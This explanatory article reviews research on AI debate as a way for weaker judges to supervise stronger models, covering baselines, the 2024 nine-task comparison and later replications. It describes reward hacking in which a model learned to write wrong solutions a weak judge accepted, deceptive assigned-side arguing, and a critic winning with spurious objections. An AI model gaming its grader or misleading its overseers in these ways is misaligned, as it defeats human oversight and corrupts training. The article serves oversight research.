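# AI debate when the judge sees everything the debaters see

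## Debate, direct answering and shared inputs

AI debate is a method of supervising AI systems in which two models argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge reads the exchange and picks one. The judge can be a person or another model, and is usually weaker than the debaters. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train models whose work people can no longer check unaided. Most experiments since then have tested only whether the judge gets more questions right after reading a debate than without one. Debate helps when the debaters can read material that the judge cannot, typically a long story. When the judge sees everything the debaters see, debate "does not consistently outperform judges answering directly", according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

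### Why anyone wants a weaker judge

Developers train language models partly on judgements of their output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank answers, and those judgements train a reward model, which is used to train the language model. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another model does the grading. Both methods depend on graders that can tell good answers from bad ones. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the graders cannot do this, training rewards answers that merely sound true. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task needs.

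Weak graders are already a practical concern. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, expect that developers may well use each generation of models to grade the next. They imitated this by training a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. When the judge worked alone, the reward kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, a form of reward hacking. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that accepting a bad answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is fine, which does more harm than withholding a reward from a good answer.

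Debate adds an opponent who has a reason to find flaws in an answer. In the original game, two agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. The judge then names a winner, and one agent's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could not have listed all these considerations, but it only has to follow a single line of argument to a point it can assess. Irving and colleagues hope this will work because they assume, subject to testing, that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

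"AI safety via debate" also gives a mathematical analogy. Let H(q, x) be the verdict of a limited judge who looks at a question q and a supporting argument x. With one adviser, the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts". With an opponent who answers y, the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts", which covers harder problems, and each further round extends the range. If the number of rounds may grow with the size of the question, and both sides play perfectly, a judge limited to computations of polynomial length can decide every problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in many board games. With only one adviser, the same judge could check only answers that come with a short proof. The theorem does not cover human judges or how well actual models argue. It also requires that the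 debaters cannot fake what they reveal to the judge, which matters for knowledge questions. For example, two agents cannot usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever shows the coin.

### One debate from start to finish

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), an earlier Google DeepMind paper, includes its prompts in full, so readers can follow the procedure step by step. One of its questions is when an artificial intelligence first beat a professional at the board game Go. The options are 1996 and 2016, and the answer key has 2016. The example below follows the paper's procedure, with speeches added for illustration.

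The debaters are two copies of one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, called Alice and Bob. Alice always defends the first option and Bob the second, so Alice has to argue for 1996 whatever the model believes. Researchers call these assigned sides. Each debater receives the question, both options, its own side, the transcript so far, and instructions to persuade a judge who "may know less than you" and to keep each speech within 150 words. Before each speech, the debater writes out its thinking, which neither the opponent nor the judge sees.

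In the first round both write at once, without seeing each other's text. Alice might claim that a program of the 1990s, Handtalk, had already beaten a professional. Bob might cite AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in 2016. For the second round the prompt tells each debater to list the biggest flaws in the other's case, so Bob can point out that Alice has named neither the losing player nor the event, and Alice can reply that a famous match need not have been the first. In the third round each responds to the criticism it has received. That makes six speeches, or at most 900 words. (In the main experiments the model wrote four drafts of each speech and then selected the most persuasive.)

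The judge now receives the question, the two options, a line stating which debater defended which option, and the transcript. It replies with "1" or "2". It has no search engine or reference book. A judge that remembers the history of computer Go can answer without reading the debate; otherwise, it has to choose the more coherent account. The debaters are similarly limited to reasoning and parametric knowledge, meaning facts that a model holds in its weights and can state but cannot show a source for.

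### Direct answering and consultancy

To find out whether the debate helped the judge, experimenters need to know how the judge would have done without it. They have used two main comparisons, which can give quite different impressions of the same debate.

Direct answering gives the judge only the question and the options. Kenton and colleagues call this "QA without article", and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) calls it the "naive" judge. It reveals cases in which the judge already knew the answer, perhaps because the question was in its training data. Carro and colleagues measure the same thing by asking each judge for an answer before and after the debate. Elasky and colleagues use "Direct QA" differently, to mean that a model solves the problem from scratch without seeing a candidate answer, which measures how hard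 the task is for that model.

In consultancy, a single model, the consultant, argues for one answer without an opponent while the judge questions it. Michael and colleagues introduced it, and in their version the consultant defends a randomly assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. They meant this as a worst case of RLHF, in which a non-expert faces an expert who may be lying. Kenton and colleagues reproduce a session on the Go question in which the consultant had to defend 1996. The judge asked for the names of the program and the player. The consultant named the program, Handtalk, but not the player. When the judge pressed again, it replied that records from those days are hard to find, and the judge chose 2016.

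Judges are often less alert than that, which lowers their accuracy under this design. Suppose a judge believes a share *t* of the consultants who are right and a share *f* of those who are wrong. If the two kinds are equally common, the judge's accuracy is ½*t* + ½(1 − *f*), or ½ + ½(*t* − *f*). A judge that trusts everyone has *t* = *f* = 1 and scores 50%, the same as guessing. One that believes 90% of the right consultants and 60% of the wrong ones scores 65%, even if it could have answered 80% of the questions correctly by itself. So when debate beats consultancy, part of the margin may only reflect how much persuasive wrong consultants lower the judge's accuracy.

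Open roles let the consultant defend the answer it would itself give. In the 2024 experiments, Gemini 1.5 Pro picked the correct option on 84% of the closed questions (fixed options, no source text to consult). A judge that always deferred to it would therefore score 84% under open roles, against 50% under assigned roles. Elasky and colleagues consider assigned consultancy artificially weak for this reason and use open consultancy as their main baseline.

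Direct answering has no such handicap, because nobody is working against the judge and the judge keeps whatever it already knows. This makes direct answering the harder baseline to beat on questions where nothing is hidden. Kenton and colleagues seem to agree, since they describe consultancy as probably a weak baseline and say that strong evidence for debate would be a significant win over direct answering. When the judge lacks a text it needs, consultancy is the harder baseline. A judge on its own can then do little more than guess, while even an unreliable consultant brings some information, which is why the human judges of Khan and colleagues scored 60% alone and 78% with a consultant.

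Consultancy is still a useful baseline. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept a single chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy. Comparing debate with consultancy helps show whether a second, opposing model makes that person safer, but only a comparison with direct answering helps show whether the judge should have consulted a model at all.

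### Three regimes

Experiments on weak judges need some gap between judge and debaters, which researchers have created in different ways. Khan and colleagues distinguish three regimes and give a baseline for each.

| Regime | Difference between debaters and judge | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Information-asymmetric | The debaters have material that the judge lacks; the underlying model can be the same | Consultancy |
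| Capability-asymmetric | The debaters are stronger models than the judge | The judge model alone, with worked examples or step-by-step reasoning |
| Symmetric | None: one model plays every part | That model alone, with worked examples or step-by-step reasoning |

Tasks in the information-asymmetric regime are hidden-evidence tasks, and the first debate experiment used one. Irving and colleagues had a classifier judge handwritten digits from a few pixels that the debaters chose to reveal. With six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Later work mostly hides a story from the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) states that the experimenters created the capability gap by hiding the text. This method is convenient because any judge who can't read the text becomes a non-expert.

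In a shared-input task, such as a closed question or an image question, the judge and the debaters see the same question, options and any images. Whether the task is capability-asymmetric or symmetric depends only on which models take part. In the main comparison of the 2024 experiments, the debaters were always Gemini 1.5 Pro, so closed questions were capability-asymmetric when the judge was GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 or the small Gemma 7B, and symmetric when the judge was also Gemini 1.5 Pro. Of these models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro could read images, so every image result in that paper comes from the symmetric regime and cannot show what debate does for a weaker judge.

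The same question can also be used in both types of task. Kenton and colleagues ran a set of hard science questions twice, once as closed questions and once as a hidden-evidence task in which only the debaters could read an expert's explanation.

Debaters and judges who see the same inputs can still differ in skill and knowledge. Elasky and colleagues used ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from example grids. Given the same grids, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a debater in their study, solved 62.5% of the puzzles on its own, and Gemini 3 Flash, its judge, solved 12.5%. Knowledge can differ just as widely, because two models given the same chemistry question may have learned very different amounts of chemistry. Carro and colleagues rely on such a gap by having Claude Opus 4.5 debate before less capable models and before people without expertise in the topic. They infer the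 gap from general benchmark rankings, which they acknowledge are a limited measure. A top-ranked model may still have no more knowledge than its judge about a particular question, in which case it has little to contribute.

### The question sets and their two-option form

Four sets of multiple-choice questions recur in the shared-input experiments. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams, in subjects from mathematics to history. GPQA contains very hard biology, chemistry and physics questions that specialists wrote so that the answers would not be easy to find on the web. TruthfulQA covers topics where misconceptions are common, and language models tend to repeat these misconceptions because people do. MMMU has college-level questions that combine text with images, with the answer options in text. The closed tasks of 2024 also included two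 reasoning sets, GSM8K (school arithmetic) and PrOntoQA (artificial logic puzzles).

In a debate between two models, each model defends a different answer, so experimenters reduce each question to the correct option and one wrong one. Random guessing then scores 50% on average, instead of the 25% it would score with four options. A judge with 75% accuracy is therefore halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

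When a four-option question is cut to two options, the judge's accuracy can depend on which wrong option is kept. Kenton and colleagues kept one at random. Khan and colleagues, on their reading-comprehension questions, kept the wrong answer that human annotators had marked as the best distractor. Suppose a judge has narrowed the four options down to the right one and one tempting mistake, and would guess at random between them. It scores 50% on the full question. A random cut removes the tempting mistake two times out of three, after which the judge is certain, so its accuracy rises to ⅔ + ⅓ × ½, or about 83%. If the best distractor is kept, its accuracy stays at 50%. A random cut therefore makes direct answering look strong and leaves debate less room to improve on it.

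Giving the judge the same inputs as the debaters probably also makes the debates worse. Khan and colleagues found that on datasets such as MMLU, it can be very difficult to argue persuasively for the wrong answer, and a model trained to be honest will often concede or admit that its own argument is wrong. They tried to prevent this by rewording the prompts, without success. Such concessions reveal the right answer to the judge and inflate the score for debate, so they cannot explain why debate so often fails to beat direct answering on these questions.

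## The 2024 comparison on nine tasks

The finding that debate adds little when nothing is hidden from the judge rests largely on *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, which Kenton and colleagues presented at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, in 2024. Khan and colleagues had already found that debate did no better than direct answering on a few datasets without a hidden text. But their judge in those trials was the same model as the debaters, so the results had little bearing on whether a weak judge gains from hearing stronger models argue. Kenton and colleagues used three judges weaker than the debaters and a fourth that was the same model.

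### How the experiment worked

The study has nine tasks with 128 questions each.

| Type of task | Tasks | Questions | Material that only the debaters see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-evidence | QuALITY (stories), BoolQ (Wikipedia articles), GPQA with an expert's explanation | 384 | The story, article or explanation |
| Closed questions | MMLU, TruthfulQA, GPQA, GSM8KQA, PrOntoQA | 640 | None |
| Image questions | MMMU | 128 | None |

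The five closed tasks give the judge different kinds of options. MMLU, TruthfulQA and GPQA offer two short answers to a question. In GSM8KQA, the judge chooses between two short Python programs. Kenton and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro write 32 programs for each school arithmetic problem, ran them, and kept one that produced the right answer and one that did not. PrOntoQA gives a set of made-up premises and asks, for instance, whether it is true that Fae is not herbivorous. The correct option is a chain of reasoning, and the wrong option is the same chain with statements changed to their opposites. Because the options in these last two tasks include the working, a judge answering directly can check it line by line. This probably leaves the debaters less to add than when the options are bare answers.

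Each debate followed the procedure of the Go example, in which two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro argue assigned sides for three rounds, with private reasoning, and each speech is the best of four drafts (the "best-of-4" setting). The six speeches took 24 drafts and six selections, or 30 calls to the model, before judging. Across all settings the study used about five million calls. By default the judge answered without seeing worked examples or writing out any reasoning. Most questions went through the procedure twice, with the two options swapped the second time, and each pair counts as one result in the error bars.

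The experimenters assigned the sides, so the judge couldn't pick up hints from a strong model's choice of which side to defend, and the judge could see both options anyway. On a closed question, any gain over direct answering therefore has to come from what the debaters wrote.

### Results on closed questions, judge by judge

On the hidden-evidence tasks, debate beat direct answering for every judge except Gemma 7B, but on the closed questions it did so for only one judge out of four.

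| Judge | Compared with the debaters | Accuracy with debate, against direct answering |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Much weaker | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Weaker | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Weaker | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | The same model | Lower |

The p-values come from a paired permutation test. Each question has two results from the judge, one labeled "debate" and one labeled "no debate". If debate made no difference, the labels would be interchangeable. The test therefore swaps the labels at random within pairs, repeats this 10,000 times, and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the real one. For GPT-3.5, that happened in about 3.7% of the reshuffles, which is below the 5% threshold Kenton and colleagues use for significance.

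The results don't establish that debate worked for GPT-3.5 and did nothing for Gemini 1.0 Pro. As an invented example, suppose debate changes a judge's verdict on 128 of the 640 closed questions, and each question counts once. If it corrects 76 mistakes and introduces 52 new ones, the judge gains 3.8 percentage points, with a p-value of about 0.04. If it corrects 74 and introduces 54, the judge gains 3.1 points, with a p-value of about 0.09. A different outcome on just two questions moves the result across the 5% significance threshold. Kenton and colleagues also describe the two models as roughly similar in judging ability, so there is no obvious reason why debate should help one and not the other.

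With as many questions as in this example, a real gain or loss of two or three points could easily come out as "not significant", but a gain of ten points would almost certainly have been significant.

Another reason for caution about the GPT-3.5 result is that debate was compared with direct answering on closed questions four times, once for each judge. If debate had no effect on any judge and the four tests were independent, at least one p-value would still fall below 0.05 about 19% of the time. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, would require a p-value below 0.0125, and the GPT-3.5 result has a p-value of 0.037. This gain, the only one in the closed-question comparison, may be real, but the evidence for it is weak.

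Each of these results pools all five closed tasks, so a gain on one kind of question could offset a loss on another. The paper plots accuracy for individual tasks, but those estimates are much noisier because each task has only 128 questions. In the invented example, the standard error of the gain would be about 4 points on 128 questions, compared with about 1.8 points on all 640.

### Why the two middle judges count most

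Kenton and colleagues regard GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as the judges most relevant to scalable oversight, and they interpret the results for these two together as showing a small benefit from debate or none. They set aside the other two judges, each for a different reason.

Gemini 1.5 Pro judged debates between copies of itself. On closed questions the debaters had no knowledge or skill that the judge lacked, so the result reveals little about weak judges supervising strong models. Debate may have made this judge worse because it already answered 84% of the closed questions correctly by itself, which left far more right answers to lose than mistakes to correct. Half of what it read was an argument for the wrong answer, written by a model as capable as itself. If reading the debates made it abandon 5% of its right answers, it would lose about four per 100 questions, and it would have to correct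 more than a quarter of its 16 mistakes to break even.

Gemma 7B had the opposite problem. Kenton and colleagues think it was probably too weak to learn anything valuable from a debate. Other results support this. Gemma was the only judge that did no better with debate on the hidden-evidence tasks, where the speeches quoted a text it needed and could not see. When the experimenters put six worked examples into its prompt, it failed to give usable answers to debates on three tasks (QuALITY, GPQA with explanations and GSM8KQA). They suspect from some of the transcripts that the longer prompts caused this, and a model that struggles with a long exchange can't learn much from the arguments in it.

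Leaving Gemma out is reasonable, but it removes the judge with the widest gap from the debaters, and debate is meant for a future in which that gap is wide. Gemma's accuracy also fell with debate, although it could have kept its own answers by ignoring the speeches. A person is unlikely to lose track of 900 words in the way a small model might, so Gemma is a poor stand-in for a human judge. It may be a fair stand-in for a cheap model that a developer uses to grade answers in bulk. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) later reported a similar pattern with newer models, in which debate improved on consultancy only when the weak judge was above a certain level of capability.

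The study's evidence about weak judges and closed questions comes from two models and 640 questions. That is enough to make a large benefit from debate unlikely for judges and debaters of that generation, but too little to distinguish a benefit of a few points from none.

### Why debate still beat consultancy

Debate beat consultancy on the closed questions, the result Kenton and colleagues find encouraging. In a debate, one debater always argues for the right answer. In half of the consultancy sessions, the consultant argued for the wrong answer and nobody argued for the right one, so the judge had only its own knowledge to set against a fluent argument.

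That advocate also tends to win. In a separate part of the study, the experimenters paired five debaters of different strength in single-round debates and gave each two Elo ratings, computed from wins and losses as in chess, one for when it defended right answers and one for when it defended wrong ones. Every debater had a higher rating when it was right, and arguing for the truth was often easier, particularly on closed tasks. An opponent who is right can therefore undo much of the harm that a persuasive wrong argument does, but this only brings the judge back towards the accuracy it had before it heard any arguments. That is consistent with debate beating consultancy while roughly matching direct answering.

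Debate's margin over consultancy may also grow as models improve, even if debate itself gets no better, because a consultant with an assigned side becomes an easier baseline to beat. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how judges' existing beliefs affect oversight, cites earlier experiments in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. It also notes later criticism of assigned-side consultancy as a benchmark, and a proposal to measure instead how far a method rewards telling the truth over deceiving. In the 2024 experiment, the weaker judges under open roles were less accurate with debate than with consultancy on closed questions, which gives the critics some support.

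### Changing the number of rounds, the drafts, the examples and the turn order

Kenton and colleagues changed one setting at a time to test whether some detail of the procedure was causing debate's weak results. None of the changes made a consistent difference, although here too an effect of a few points could have gone unnoticed.

The number of rounds matters most to the theory, but cutting the debate from three rounds to one had no significant effect on accuracy. A one-round debate is just two independent essays with no rebuttals. The result somewhat weakens the case for debate, because in the mathematical analogy each further exchange lets the judge settle harder questions, and because a debater's main advantage over a consultant is being able to catch an opponent's mistakes. On these tasks, any benefit to the judge seems to have come from having both sides stated. Kenton and colleagues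 call the result a mildly negative sign and suggest that models trained to debate might make better use of the later rounds.

Later experiments give mixed evidence on whether rebuttals matter. In 2026, Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from their debates about code and logic and saw no measurable change in the judge's performance, but their debaters were also untrained. When Kenton and colleagues trained models with debate in 2026, a weaker judge led to faster reward hacking, and adding a round in which the solver could answer its critic offset this.

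The second change was to use one draft of each speech instead of choosing the best of four. Choosing the best draft is an easy way to imitate training, since both push a debater towards speeches that persuade. If debate works as its proponents hope, more persuasive debaters should make judges more accurate, because the side with the truth has more to gain from arguing well. Kenton and colleagues report that the extra drafts raised the debaters' Elo ratings, but going down to one draft did not substantially lower accuracy. The selection therefore seems to have made the speeches more persuasive without making the judge significantly more accurate, which they count as another mildly negative sign.

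Four drafts is a small amount of selection, and the debater model, rather than the judge, chose among them, so the chosen draft may not have been the one the judge would have found most convincing. Stronger selection might give a different result. Kenton and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment by Gould and colleagues (2026) that also used best-of-N selection in place of training. Adding a critic improved accuracy in that experiment, but optimising the critic further through self-play added little.

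A third possibility is that the judges did not know how to judge a debate. Developers tune their models on direct questions, and users mostly ask direct questions, so models are used to answering them but not to weighing six speeches by two opponents. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this favoured direct answering. Putting six worked examples in the judge's prompt is an easy way to make the format more familiar, but it brought no significant improvement overall. This is some evidence against the explanation, but it is not decisive, because six examples can show a model what a verdict looks like without teaching it to notice a bad argument. Kenton and colleagues propose fine-tuning judges on debates, which would be a much stronger test. They also tried letting the judge reason in writing before it answered, which made no difference or lowered its accuracy.

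Finally, Kenton and colleagues changed the turn order so that Alice spoke first and Bob could read her speech before writing his own. This meant Bob always had the last word. Accuracy did not differ significantly, and they conclude that the asymmetry is unimportant.

That conclusion holds for accuracy but perhaps not for fairness between the debaters. Suppose a judge is right 75% of the time on average, and speaking second raises a debater's chance of winning by ten percentage points. The judge will be right 85% of the time when the second speaker defends the right answer and 65% of the time when the first speaker does, which still averages 75% if the two cases are equally common. A preference for the second speaker could therefore be large without changing average accuracy. It would matter in training because it would reward debaters for speaking second. Carro and colleagues avoided having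 debaters take turns for this reason, citing their own earlier evidence that turn-taking can bias the judge towards the second speaker.

### Untrained debaters and old models

All of these experiments used debate only at inference. The researchers prompted finished models to argue and did not train them on the outcome. The theoretical case for accurate verdicts applies only once training has taught the debaters to play well. Kenton and colleagues think it is sensible to test models without this training first, but they stress that training may lead to different findings, which is one of their reasons for remaining optimistic.

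Two years later Kenton and colleagues had some evidence for that, from the mathematics experiment in which training with a judge alone had led to reward hacking. When they added a critic that argued against each solution, the model's peak accuracy on the test problems was 74.7%, against 72.6% with the judge alone. Training with an answer key, a rough upper limit, gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. They attach more importance to the fact that, with debate, accuracy stayed near its peak as training went on. They limited the critic to 150 words because in early trials without a limit it won almost every time by writing at length. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

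This makes the 2024 results weaker evidence about debate as a training method, but it doesn't overturn them. The 2024 baseline was a judge choosing between two options without help, while the 2026 baseline was a judge grading a solution without a critic. A critic can make a judge harder to fool over thousands of training steps without helping it pick the right answer to an exam question.

Another limit, which Kenton and colleagues note, is that honesty training may have hampered a debater or consultant told to defend a falsehood. They would like to see the study repeated with models trained only to be helpful. But that handicap, like the concessions Khan and colleagues saw, would tend to raise the score for debate, so it cannot explain the weak results on closed questions.

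The models are also old. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest of the four, is several generations behind current models, and a judge that might count as weak in 2026 can be much stronger than the 2024 debaters were. The p-values are therefore weak evidence about current systems. It is more useful to know whether the same pattern appears when stronger models debate before judges that are weaker than the debaters but far better than GPT-3.5.

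### Has anyone repeated it with newer models?

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the nine-task comparison using models from 2025 or 2026. Several experiments are similar, but each differs from it in an important way.

Carro and colleagues stayed closest to this design. They kept the assigned sides and the three rounds, hid no text from the judge, and used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters. They replaced the standard datasets with 100 pairs of claims they wrote themselves, covering ten little-known scientific and technological developments such as mirror life. They also required each debater to stay consistent with a general position on the topic, to keep the two from drifting into agreement.

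When the experimenters did not first steer the judge towards a belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% before the debate to 90.4% after it (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (p = 0.068). The weaker models showed no comparable gain in most of the other settings, and some became less accurate. Much as in 2024, one judge's gain was just inside the 5% threshold and another judge did not gain. The two judges started at almost the same accuracy and read debates by the same model, so neither starting accuracy nor debater quality explains why one improved and the other apparently got worse. The difference may lie in how each model processes arguments, but with p-values this close to the threshold, part of it could be chance.

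*Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) uses the right kind of question, but its main results concern how well the debaters performed, not whether the judge became more accurate. Eleven models debated 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with GPT-4o as judge. Every model met every other model twice on each question, for a total of 5,500 debates. The paper ranked the models by how often they won, as an alternative to ranking them by exam scores.

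In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate again beat consultancy for every type of judge. After a debate, GPT-4o reached 69.8% accuracy and the small model Qwen2.5-7B reached 70.7%, a difference that was not significant. Judges given human-like personas did better, at up to 78.5%. This extends the 2024 finding about consultancy to newer judges and to disputed factual claims, but it does not show whether debate also beats direct answering.

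In 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested weaker judges on problems where nothing was hidden from the judge, and debate helped in three of five pairings of debater and judge. But their critic was allowed to agree with the solution it was assessing, and their main baseline was open consultancy. They say the results are difficult to compare directly with those from 2024 because the procedures, tasks and judges differed, and they do not try to reconcile the two. How they chose problems may help explain why nobody has repeated the original comparison. They surveyed the available benchmarks and found that most were either too easy for current models or had unreliable answer keys. If a judge can answer nearly all the questions by itself, debate can barely improve on direct answering, so a repetition would probably find no benefit however good the method is.

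## What debate passes on when evidence is hidden

A debater who has read a story can show the passage that settles a question to a judge who hasn't read it. Suppose this happens in half of all debates, and the judge guesses between two answers in the rest. The judge then scores ½ + ½ × ½, or 75%, without weighing any arguments. In a shared-input task, the judge already has every passage the debaters could show, so debate cannot raise the judge's score this way. Any gain has to come from the arguments, or from facts that the debaters assert and the judge cannot look up.

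Results from hidden-evidence tasks apply to shared-input tasks only to the extent that the debaters' arguments, rather than the passages they quoted, improved the judge's accuracy. Most of these experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories. Together they allow a rough estimate of how much the arguments helped, because some judges saw only quotations, some also saw arguments, and some could read the story.

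### Quotations from a story the judge cannot read

Khan and colleagues reported the largest gain. They used science-fiction stories, mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, that their human judges were unlikely to have read. The median story was about 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long. They kept a question only if every annotator with unlimited time, but fewer than half of the hurried annotators, had answered it correctly. The debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, and each speech was the most persuasive of 16 drafts.

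The debaters also had a quotation tool. When a debater marked words as a quotation, a program looked for an exact match in the story, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and labelled the quotation verified or unverified. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations. It thus received some lines that certainly came from the story, along with claims about the story that it could not check.

| Judge | Question and options only | With a consultant | With debate | With the whole story |
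|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% | Not tested |

Debate gave the model judge about 62% of the gain it would have got from reading the story. With the unrounded debate score, the calculation is (75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48), or 27.6 / 44.5. The same calculation for consultancy gives about 13%. Khan and colleagues report 60% for debate on their larger set of 400 questions.

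The share for human judges is less certain, because nobody gave them the stories. Khan and colleagues treat 89%, the accuracy of QuALITY's own annotators on its hard questions, as a lower bound for people who have read the text. Debate recovered 28 of 29 points if the ceiling is 89%, but only 28 of 40, or 70%, if it is 100%. The 60% baseline also came from a separate batch of only 24 questions, so both figures are rough.

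These are large gains from a transcript of at most 900 words, a small fraction of a typical story's length. Whatever the mechanism, the transcript is useful to a judge who has no time to read the source.

### Quotations without arguments

Khan and colleagues also tested which part of the transcript helped. They ran debates in which the debaters could only quote, only argue, or do both. The model judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments alone. Consultancy produced the same order.

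Their explanation is that a debater on the wrong side can lie more easily in its own words than in words from the story. They still kept the arguments in their main experiments because arguments with quotations are easier for people to read and closer to how people use language models. Their main result therefore comes from a format that was less accurate than quotations alone, at least for the model judge.

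Other findings in the paper also suggest that much of the gain was retrieval, meaning that the debaters found relevant text and passed it on:

- When human judges gave the wrong verdict after a debate, the debater on the right side had chosen its quotations poorly in 67% of cases. It had failed to answer its opponent adequately in 26%. (One verdict could have several causes.)
- In a survey that 16 of the human judges completed, 81% reported relying mostly on quotations.
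- Model judges were most accurate after only one or two rounds, so further rebuttals did not help them.

Kenton and colleagues similarly conclude from the ablation that verified quotations contributed more to the judge's accuracy than argument did. They add that people supervising a much more capable system may not have a tool for verifying quotations. Elasky and colleagues more cautiously say that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that some of the gain came from retrieving evidence rather than from checking answers better.

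Retrieval can't be the whole explanation, though, because the consultants had the same quotation tool and twice as many words per speech, yet they brought the model judge only to 54%. A consultant defending the wrong answer can quote lines that seem to support it and leave out the line that refutes it. In 74% of the wrong verdicts after consultancy, the human judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to look for that evidence and show it to the judge.

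This advantage may require only a second person searching the text, without any exchange between the two sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* includes a condition called double consultancy, which helps separate the effect of the second search from that of the exchange. The judge reads arguments from one consultant for each answer, but the consultants don't respond to each other.

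| Questions | Single consultancy | Double consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Hard | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

Hearing both sides accounts for 8.7 of the 9 points by which debate beat a single consultant on the easy questions, and 5.3 of the 9 points on the hard questions. The remaining 3.7 points on the hard questions may come from the exchange. But the same paper found judges equally accurate after one turn of debate and after two, so this remainder is not clear evidence that rebuttals matter.

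Khan and colleagues would probably accept much of this. They state that their results apply only where debaters can show the judge verified evidence, because a debater could otherwise invent a different story in which its answer is correct. They also expect useful forms of debate to rest on such evidence, for example trusted sources or experimental data, so they think future versions should keep quotation. That seems reasonable for questions with a source to quote, but it gives little support to debates about parametric knowledge, which they acknowledge a debater may not be able to cite or verify with any tool.

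A pure retrieval account does not obviously predict another of their findings. When they made debaters more persuasive, judges became more accurate, and the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. Quotations may again be part of the reason, since the stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations and fewer fake ones. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement would remain if the number and quality of quotations stayed fixed.

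### Judges who could open the story

Two experiments from 2022 used QuALITY and found no benefit from debate. In both, the judges could look at the story.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to read stories and argue for one of two answers in up to 500 characters. Each writer also picked one to three short snippets from the story to support the argument. Then 194 crowdworkers had 90 seconds to choose between the answers. All of them could open the story, which was usually about 5,000 words long. Depending on the condition, they saw nothing else, the snippets, or both the snippets and the arguments.

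For about half of the questions, the wrong option had misled hurried readers and careful readers had judged it the best distractor. On these, the workers scored 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with snippets and 71.7% with snippets and arguments. Workers who reported in a later survey that they had read the snippets had been more accurate than those who did not, but reading the arguments made no significant difference. About a quarter of the respondents said they mistrusted the arguments.

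These writers never answered each other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They selected the best 16 of 32 judges and allowed up to five minutes per judgement. Every judge saw the story and the snippets. With only a mild incentive to abstain when unsure, judges gave the correct answer 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with opening arguments and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the researchers also found no benefit with a stronger incentive to abstain.

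One question in that experiment shows how an argument can mislead a judge even when the quotation is real. The question is about the main concern of an alien ship that has captured some people. The correct answer is to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the same line, in which the ship worries that its masters will be displeased if the captives arrive damaged. The writer defending the wrong answer argued that such a demand is typical of bounty hunters. The story never mentions bounty hunters, but no quotation can prove that, so a judge who cannot search the text has to take the other writer's word for it.

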